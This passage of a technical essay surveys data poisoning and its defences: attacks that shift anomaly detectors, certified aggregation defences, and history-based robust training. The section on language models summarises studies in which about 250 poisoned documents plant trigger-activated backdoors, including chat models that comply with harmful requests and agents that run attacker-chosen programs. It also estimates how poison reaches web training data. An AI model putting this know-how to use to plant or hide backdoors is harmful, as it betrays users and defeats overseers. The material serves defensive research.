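A robust centre gives no protection here because the detector doesn't use one. It classifies an input by how many training points lie within a fraction of a σ of it. The poisoning moves the median by only 0.006σ. If the attacker sends another 0.5% spread out just below the centre, the median doesn't move at all, while the cluster moves as before.

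An operator who watches other signs won't notice much either. The detector still accepts nearly all honest readings, so the false-alarm rate doesn't change, and the cap on false alarms that stopped a moving centroid would never take effect. By the tenth round, the detector accepts the original region and a separate one from about 5.2σ to 5.7σ. Readings between the two, where the cluster passed through, set off the alarm again.

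The operator could switch to a median with a fixed radius, which would keep flagging readings at 5.7σ. But that detector would also flag any legitimate group of readings far from the centre, which is why the operator wanted a density estimate.

### Why a small ε says little about rare inputs

A small share of poison hardly matters near the middle of the data, where honest readings are common, but honest readings far out are so rare that nearly every reading there can come from the attacker.

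Adding a share ε of poison changes the probability of any event by at most ε. This is a strong guarantee for an event that happens half the time, but it still allows 0.5% poison to make an event that occurs once in a million honest readings 5,000 times as common.

The same thing happens with classifiers. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyses an attacker who shifts a small share of the training inputs by a fixed amount and relabels them. The most effective direction for the shift is the one in which the density of the clean data falls fastest. If the clean data lie entirely within a lower-dimensional subspace, the shift can be arbitrarily small. The paper's theory doesn't cover density detectors, but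 in it, too, poison works best where there is little honest data.

A guarantee about average error can also leave room for a targeted attack. If a defence guarantees that poison raises the average error by at most 0.1 percentage points, the model may still fail on every input of a type that makes up 0.1% of honest data. If the attacker uses a trigger that never occurs in honest data, the model can fail whenever the trigger appears without any rise in average error.

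*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, by Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), studies how well any method can do when the attacker knows which input the model will have to classify. It assumes that some rule in the class being learned is always right, and that the attacker can replace a share ε of the training data. The smallest error that a learner can guarantee is then proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with 10 features the VC dimension is 11, so ε = 0.1% gives an error of around 1.1%, ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 features the product is about 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

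*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) shows that learning is possible if the number of poisoned points grows more slowly than the data set. If the attacker poisons a fixed share of the data, the expected error may rise to one.

Even the favourable results cover most inputs rather than all of them. Hanneke and colleagues draw the input at random from the honest distribution and then tell the attacker which one it is. An error of 1% means that about 1 in 100 such inputs is vulnerable. An attacker who designs an intrusion isn't drawing it at random from honest data, so it could easily be one of the vulnerable inputs or fall outside the distribution.

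### 250 documents in a language model

Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and much of their training text comes from public web pages where anyone can post. Earlier research on poisoning this text usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

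They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, with three random seeds for each setting, including runs with half and double the usual amount of text for the two smaller sizes.

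The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

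Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned two chat models (trained them further on a smaller, specialised data set) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

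One likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence against the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Either way, the number of poisoned examples matters more here than in the density example, where the cluster must keep a minimum share of the data.

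The experiments did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They covered only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more poison. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a program of the attacker's choice. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

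Hu and colleagues then lowered the rate for the rare string, using one training run per setting. The backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, compared with 20.0% at the full rate in the same series. It never appeared without the trigger. So backdoors can survive post-training, but this one needed far more than 250 documents to work reliably. The results at the lowest rates are noisy, since the backdoor worked on only 0.8% of prompts at the higher rate of 0.01%.

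*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. This supports measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples instead of their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

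Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor by itself, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. From the clean examples, the model learns that the unusual behaviour goes with the trigger and not with the task in general. Here, adding clean examples lowers ε but strengthens the attack, so a screen that judges each example separately may underestimate the danger.

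An attacker also has to get documents into the training text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set after filtering. At that rate, 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.

### Certificates for a single prediction

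Some defences do protect individual predictions. They count poisoned points and don't rely on estimating anything accurately. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed the following method for classifiers:

1. Assign each training point to one of k parts using a fixed rule that depends only on the point itself, so that adding a point never moves any other.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
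3. For a new input, let all k classifiers vote and return the winner.

Adding or removing one training point changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 classifiers cast 34 votes for one class, 13 for the runner-up and three for other classes. Each poisoned point can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After ten such changes the vote is 24 to 23 and the prediction is unchanged. This input is therefore certified against ten poisoned points, which is half the lead, rounded down (with a small correction for ties).

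The certificate makes no assumption about where the poison lies or how clean data are distributed, so it holds for inliers too. It also applies if the training set is already poisoned. If ten or fewer of its points came from an attacker, removing them would not change the winner of the vote.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The certified number in the table is the largest attack size for which the method both correctly classifies and certifies at least half of the test images.

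| Data set | Training images | Parts | Certified number of points | As a share of the data | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 0.75% | 95.9% |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 93.4% |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 0.02% | 70.2% |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 0.01% | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 0.05% | 89.2% |

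The certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, so a large certificate requires many parts, which leaves each classifier with very little training data. With 3,000 parts, each digit classifier saw about 20 images and got only half of the test images right. On harder tasks, such as classifying the photographs, adding parts lowers both the accuracy and the certificate.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) later raised the share of certified test images by at most 3 to 5 percentage points on the same three data sets, with no loss of accuracy. Some related certificates cover only the accuracy on a whole group of inputs, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) distinguishes these from certificates for one specific input. An operator worried about one intrusion needs a certificate for that specific input.

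According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), these certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool the classifiers if they were trained on unpoisoned data.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lists three demanding requirements: training and storing up to thousands of models, running all of them for every prediction, and having potentially thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs.

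Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the approach to language models. They certified that an attacker who can poison only a limited number of examples cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. A version that fine-tuned only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its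 certificate fell to 163 examples and its accuracy to 54%.

This certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in every one and could win the vote. To certify against the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, a developer would have to train hundreds of language models from scratch on separate text.

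The same method works for an anomaly detector, with "accept" and "flag" as the two classes. Suppose an operator splits 10,000 readings into 50 parts and fits the density detector from the travelling-cluster example to each. If all 50 detectors flag the intrusion, the certificate guarantees that 24 poisoned readings can't change the verdict. But each part has only 200 readings, so a single poisoned reading makes up 0.5% of its part, which is enough to make that detector accept the intrusion. An attacker who knows how readings are assigned to parts therefore needs 26 poisoned readings, one in each of 26 parts. The attacker would have needed 28 against one detector trained on all the data, so splitting the data gives the operator a guarantee without making the attack harder.

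Using more parts would make the attack harder but cause more false alarms. With 500 parts of 20 readings each, the attacker needs 251 readings, or about 2.5% of the data. But 20 readings give a detector little information about the tails, and the majority would start to flag honest readings at about 2.4σ. By a rough calculation, the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.27% to about 1.6%.

The certificate also compares only two training sets, one with the poison and one without. If the detector screens its own training data, a few poisoned readings in one round can change which honest readings enter the next round's training set, and each one added or removed also counts as a changed point.

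## What must be added to robust estimation to bound gradual poisoning?

A robust estimator limits the error an attacker can cause in one training set, as long as the attacker's share of the data stays small. It can't keep that share small or stop an old error from carrying over into the next round, so an operator has to add safeguards for both. Most of these safeguards slow the detector's response to genuine change.

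### Comparing each model with an old trusted sample

Suppose every weekly retraining moves a detector's centre by 0.01σ in the same direction, and the operator estimates the centre each time as the mean of 1,000 points. Each mean has a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.032σ, so the difference between two means has a standard error of 0.045σ. The weekly change is less than a quarter of that, too small to detect by comparing consecutive weeks. After 50 weeks the centre has moved 0.5σ, about 11 standard errors of the difference, and an operator who kept the first week's data can easily detect the shift.

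The operator can turn this comparison into a limit by rejecting any new model whose centre lies more than three standard errors, or 0.134σ, from the mean of the trusted sample. The attacker then can't move the centre farther than that, however long the attack lasts. A detector that adds up weekly changes, each biased by 0.066σ, is off by 3.4σ after a year if the operator doesn't make this check, which would typically reject the third week's model. The filters on network coordinates had no such check.

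The comparison works less well when each point has many measurements. With 10,000 measurements, two means of 1,000 points each are about 4.5σ apart by chance alone. A real shift of 0.5σ in an unknown direction increases that distance by less than it normally varies from week to week. If the operator suspects a particular intrusion and compares the means only in the direction of that intrusion, the shift is again 11 standard errors.

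Comparing centres also does nothing against the travelling cluster, which moved the median by only 0.006σ. The operator should instead compare verdicts, which they can do by keeping a fixed list of inputs that the first, trusted detector flagged and testing every retrained detector on it. If the list includes a reading of 3.5σ, the detector fails this test after the second retraining, when the edge of its accepted region passes 3.54σ. With thousands of measurements, nobody can list every input worth testing, so this protects mainly against intrusions that the operator already anticipates.

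However, genuine change raises the same alarm. If legitimate traffic drifts by 0.01σ a week, it reaches the detector's 0.134σ limit after about 14 weeks, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the new behaviour. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of internet-connected devices, suggests that such an alarm is weak evidence of an attack. Only a very small share of its drift detector's alarms coincided with poisoning attacks.

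An operator who gets tired of the alarms may replace the trusted sample with recent data. If the operator does this every three months without an independent check, the attacker gains another 0.134σ each time, or about 0.54σ a year. That is still far less than 3.4σ, but the total has no upper limit.

The check can also miss an attack or become a target itself. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on automated decisions such as fraud checks, points out that when fraudsters copy legitimate customers, the input data still looks just like the reference data while the model gets worse at recognising fraud. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside them. An operator therefore can't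 judge how well the drift detector resists attack by how well the classifier does.

### Pulling the model towards a trusted centre

An operator can pull every update back a little instead of rejecting models that stray too far. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate how much this limits an attacker who watches the model and chooses each poison point accordingly. They say that earlier certified defences covered only attackers who poison a data set once.

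In their simplest example, the learner updates its centre c after each new point z by the rule

new c = (1 − η − ηs)·c + η·z,

where η is the learning rate and s is the strength of the pull towards zero. An operator can measure everything from the trusted centre, so that zero is the trusted value. Each point is poison with probability ε, and poison points must come from a fixed set of allowed values.

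Their theorem uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. For any choice of λ, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most the largest value, over all states c and all allowed poison points, of

(expected λ of the next state) − λ(c) + gain(c).

The λ terms cancel over time because the state after one step is the state before the next, so only the gains remain. The hard part is finding a λ that makes the limit low.

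For the simple example a good λ is easy to find. Suppose the attacker wants c as high as possible, honest data are centred on zero, there is no pull, and no poison point may exceed 3σ. With λ(c) = c/η, the expression becomes

[(1 − η)·c + η·ε·z]/η − c/η + c = ε·z,

which is at most 0.15σ for ε = 5%. No sequence of poison points can do better on average, however cleverly the attacker reacts. If the allowed region moves with the centre, the same calculation gives the ceiling of ε/(1 − ε) radii that Kloft and Laskov found.

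A pull of s = 0.5 lowers the limit from 0.15σ to 0.10σ. But if the honest centre moves by 1σ, the model moves only two-thirds as far and stays wrong by 0.33σ, even with no attacker. Bose and colleagues let the operator set this trade-off with a weight on the worst-case loss. They choose the settings by simulating many plausible honest distributions, because an operator rarely knows the real one in advance.

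Like Kloft and Laskov's ceiling, this limit covers a long-run average and doesn't rule out chance swings or bursts of poison at quiet times.

### Limits on each source

To keep ε low, an operator has to control who supplies the data. Suppose a server has 1,000 honest client addresses that each send one request a day, and the operator trains on at most one request per address per day. An attacker might send, from one address, the 179 requests needed to hide the most distant exploit in Kloft and Laskov's tests. That laptop would supply only 0.1% of the training data, and the attack would fail.

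The attacker can respond by getting more addresses. With m fake identities among h honest ones, the attacker's share is

ε = m/(m + h).

The attacker needs 53 identities to supply 5% of the data, 179 to carry out the exploit, and 1,000 to supply half of the data, at which point no estimator works. Posing as many participants is called a Sybil attack, and several of the papers that rely on a cap mention it. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, note that when users contribute data, one attacker can pose as many users and supply far more poison than a defence expects. The cap therefore helps only if identities are expensive to obtain, and it adds almost nothing where accounts are free.

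Operators can make poisoning harder by restricting who may contribute data. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) suggests registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. Inside a company, the operator can accept training data only from machines on an inventory, so an attacker has to take over real machines. Cryptographic signatures can show which device sent a reading, but a captured sensor in a water plant will still sign its false readings.

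A cap also changes what the detector learns as normal. A backup server that sends 30% of a network's traffic would supply a tiny part of the training data, and the detector might start to flag ordinary backups. A whole office behind one shared address would count as a single client. Setting different caps for different sources avoids these problems, but an attacker who takes over the backup server then gets its higher cap.

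The limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022) assumes that no participant has more than a fixed share of corrupted data, and leaves wholly corrupted participants to later work. This assumption fits a faulty sensor that sometimes gives a bad reading, but not a fake account, which can send only poisoned data.

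### Small shifts from the same participants

If the operator knows which source sent each point, they can track each source's errors over time, which an ordinary robust estimator ignores. A source that is slightly too high every week looks normal in any one week, but honest sources rarely err in the same direction every time.

The clearest demonstrations come from distributed training, in which many computers, called workers, train one neural network together. In each round, every worker improves the current model on its own part of the data and sends its version to a central server, which combines the versions. If the server takes a plain average, one malicious worker can ruin the model, so researchers proposed robust rules for combining them. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) reported that all existing defences treated each round separately.

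They attacked three such rules. Trimmed mean handles each network parameter separately and averages the values nearest the median. Krum picks the single worker whose parameters lie closest to those of its nearest neighbours. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select workers and then applies a trimmed mean to their parameters.

The malicious workers all send the same values, each shifted from the average by a set number of standard deviations (σ) of the honest workers' values. They don't need to see honest workers' data, because they can estimate the average and σ from their own. When 24 of 50 workers are malicious, Baruch and colleagues calculate that a shift of up to 1.75σ will usually put the malicious value at the median.

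The attack was tested with 51 workers on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In one test, 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by 1σ to spoil the model. In another, 24% stayed within 0.2σ and tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a bright square in a corner of the photograph.

| Rule for combining workers | Accuracy after the spoiling attack | Accuracy on ordinary photographs after the backdoor attack | Backdoor success |
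|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | about 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | about 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | about 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | about 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The second column is converted from the drops of 28% to 66% given in the paper, which must be relative to that figure, since accuracy couldn't have fallen by 66 points.

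The plain average did best because a shift of 1σ by a fifth of the workers moves it by only 0.2σ. Krum did worst because it uses only one worker's parameters, and it selected a malicious set that deviated so slightly in each of about a million parameters that it was close to the others. But a single worker with extreme values can still corrupt a plain average, and averaging lost its advantage in a test on handwritten digits with a larger shift, where the backdoor worked every time.

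### Why a server without memory can't recover

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness extends beyond the rules that Baruch and colleagues chose. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if the messages in each round were shuffled among the workers, including any method that uses only the current round's messages. For each such method, there is a training problem on which it keeps an error of order ε·σ², however many rounds it runs, even when the problem has a single best solution that training without attackers would find.

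As in the argument about two honest sources behind one data set, malicious workers can make each round's messages look like those of honest workers with a slightly different objective. More rounds don't help a server that has no record of who sent what, because they only supply more of the same ambiguous data.

Their remedy is called worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its recent results instead of the latest one:

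new average = (1 − β)·(latest result) + β·(old average).

With β = 0.99, this covers roughly the last 100 rounds. A simpler example shows why it works. Suppose 95 of 100 workers report the true value plus random noise of 1σ, and the other five are malicious and always report a value 1σ too high. In one round, about 15 honest workers are at least that high, so the malicious ones don't stand out. Over 100 rounds, an honest worker's average is typically within 0.1σ of the truth, while a malicious worker's is still 1σ too high. To stay hidden, the malicious workers have to cut their shift to about 0.1σ, which reduces the most they can move a median from 0.066σ to about 0.0066σ.

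With momentum, the average squared gradient, which measures how far training still is from settling, shrinks in proportion to

σ·√((1/n + ε)/T),

where n is the number of workers and T is the number of rounds. This goes to zero as training continues. More workers reduce only the 1/n term, while more rounds reduce the whole expression.

The theorem allows any combining rule that is accurate enough. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed one called centred clipping, which starts from the last round's result and limits how far each worker can move it. Their proof holds when the malicious share of workers, ε, is at most 10%. The constant in their error bound is so large that at ε = 5% it allows an error of about 14 times the typical distance between two honest workers. The bound therefore shows how the error scales but doesn't give a usable figure.

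The experiments are more encouraging. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them malicious in most tests, momentum generally improved every rule. Under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, centred clipping performed almost as well as training without attackers. However, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) weakens that result by describing attackers who also use past rounds to defeat centred clipping.

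### Treating rounds as extra measurements

An anomaly detector has to be right every week, whereas training a network only has to produce a good final model. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem closer to anomaly detection. A fixed group of sensors reports in each of T rounds, and an attacker controls a share ε of them throughout. After every round, the operator must commit to an estimate of that round's true average. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors from all rounds.

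If the operator estimates each round separately and is off by e every time, the total error over T rounds is e·√T. The operator could try to reduce this error by giving each sensor a trust weight, lowering it when the sensor looks suspicious, and carrying it into the next round, but Kane and colleagues show that this can fail completely. The attacker can make each round's readings look exactly like honest readings with a slightly different average, so no sensor looks suspicious and the weights never change.

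Their solution joins all of a sensor's readings so far into one long list and runs the filter for means on these lists, so extra rounds act like extra measurements. Suppose 5% of the sensors report values 1σ too high in each of 100 rounds, and honest deviations are independent from round to round. In the direction that weights all rounds equally, each malicious sensor lies 10σ from the honest centre, and together they add almost 5σ² to a variance that should be σ². The filter can then find and remove them, although no single reading was unusual.

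This method's total error is at most O(log T) times what the best fast algorithm could achieve if it saw all the rounds before answering. The table leaves out constants and uses the natural logarithm.

| Rounds, T | Total error, each round separately (√T) | Total error, joined history (log T) | Typical error per round, joined history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
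| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 0.09 |

The logarithm appears because the operator can't go back and correct old estimates. The filter only lowers weights, and it removes at least as much weight from malicious sensors as from honest ones, so the total weight it removes is of order ε. The proof shows that removing a little weight later can't change the earlier estimates much. It applies this repeatedly to the first and second halves of the sequence, and each halving adds to the bound.

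The filter still needs on the order of d/ε² data points, where each sensor is one data point and d is its number of readings over all rounds. With one reading a week for 100 weeks and ε = 5%, that is about 40,000 sensors. Kane and colleagues also give a method whose error doesn't grow with T, but the number of sensors it needs doubles with every additional reading per sensor. They leave open whether a practical number of sensors would be enough to keep the error from growing with T.

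Real sensors also have lasting biases. For example, a sensor in the sun may always read slightly high. These biases raise the variance of unpoisoned data along the diagonal, as the daily traffic cycle did for correlated measurements. The operator then has to learn each sensor's bias from clean data or accept some consistent bias as normal.

### When the attacker changes identity

All these methods assume that the same sources stay malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the attacker can corrupt a different group in every round, their lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory.

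A source's history can even mislead. Suppose a source behaves honestly for 900 rounds and then reports values 1σ too high for 100. Its average over all 1,000 rounds is only 0.1σ too high, so its earlier honest reports mask the attack. A stolen account has this kind of record. Conversely, a repaired sensor may remain under suspicion because of its old readings.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) reduces the reliance on history in distributed training. In most rounds, each worker averages only a few gradients. In a few randomly chosen rounds it averages many, and the server scales up the corrections from these rounds to offset the bias of the others. Over T rounds of training, the method needs a memory of only about log T rounds on average, compared with about √T for momentum. Malicious workers can change identity in roughly √T rounds, or about 100 in 10,000,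 before the convergence rate suffers. A filter guards against identity changes during the large rounds, and the proof requires that honest workers' noise never exceeds a fixed limit.

These defenses do little against an attacker who plans to strike only once. Malicious sensors can report honestly until the last round and then cause the ordinary one-round error. Using history stops errors from adding up across rounds, but it doesn't lower the limit on the error in a single round.

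### Making the attacker wait

Holding new data back before training on it gives the operator time to learn more about it. If someone reports a stolen account during that time, the operator can delete the account's data before any model is trained on it.

New data has to be held back from retraining for longer than it usually takes to discover poisoning. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that when correct labels arrive late, as they often do with fraud, poisoned data may enter retraining before anyone detects it. If customers report most fraud within 60 days, a 30-day hold lets much of it through. But a longer hold makes the detector rely on older data. If honest readings drift by 0.05σ a week, a 12-week hold leaves the estimated centre 0.6σ away from the current one, and the false-alarm rate of a 3σ rule rises from 0.27% to about 0.84%.

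Wang and Feizi used delay to prove a limit on poisoning. They measure an attack by its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between its first and last poisoned points. Neither measure depends on the amount of poison. They assume that an attacker can't set the dates on data directly, but can choose when to send an item, or block an honest item and resubmit it later.

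Temporal aggregation defends against gradual poisoning by training a separate classifier on each period's data and letting the most recent ones vote. It works like the certificates for single predictions, with periods of time in place of parts of the data set. Suppose 24 monthly detectors all flag an intrusion. An attack that began within the last 11 months can have affected at most 11 of them, so at least 13 still flag it, even if the attacker supplied every point in those months. If only 20 of the 24 flagged it to begin with, the majority verdict holds against any attack that began within the last seven months.

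They tested this on about 192,000 HuffPost news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the classifiers had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 monthly classifiers, a sizeable share of the predictions was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

Training on older data lowered overall accuracy only slightly. A classifier trained on the latest month got 54.1% of headlines right, and one trained on the latest 12 months got 53.2%. But the effect varied widely by topic. With the longer period, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% for world news and rose from 52.3% to 62.3% for travel. Training each classifier on several months also lets an attack affect more classifiers. With three months per classifier, an attack that lasts three months can affect five classifiers.

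For an anomaly detector, the main drawback is the delay. When 24 monthly detectors vote, they keep flagging a new legitimate program until 13 of them have learned from data that include it, which takes more than a year. Weekly detectors would shorten this to 13 weeks, but an attacker who imitates the program would then also need only 13 weeks. Gradual poisoning is slow by design, so a patient attacker may wait that long. But they have to keep sending poison in the meantime, which gives the checks on sources and the trusted sample more time to reveal it.

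The proof also requires that each period's data affect only the classifiers trained on that period. Self-screening violates this requirement, as it did for the certificates for single predictions, and an attack in one month can then affect all later months. An operator can keep the guarantee by leaving each month's data unscreened, or by screening every month with one fixed detector trained on the old trusted sample.
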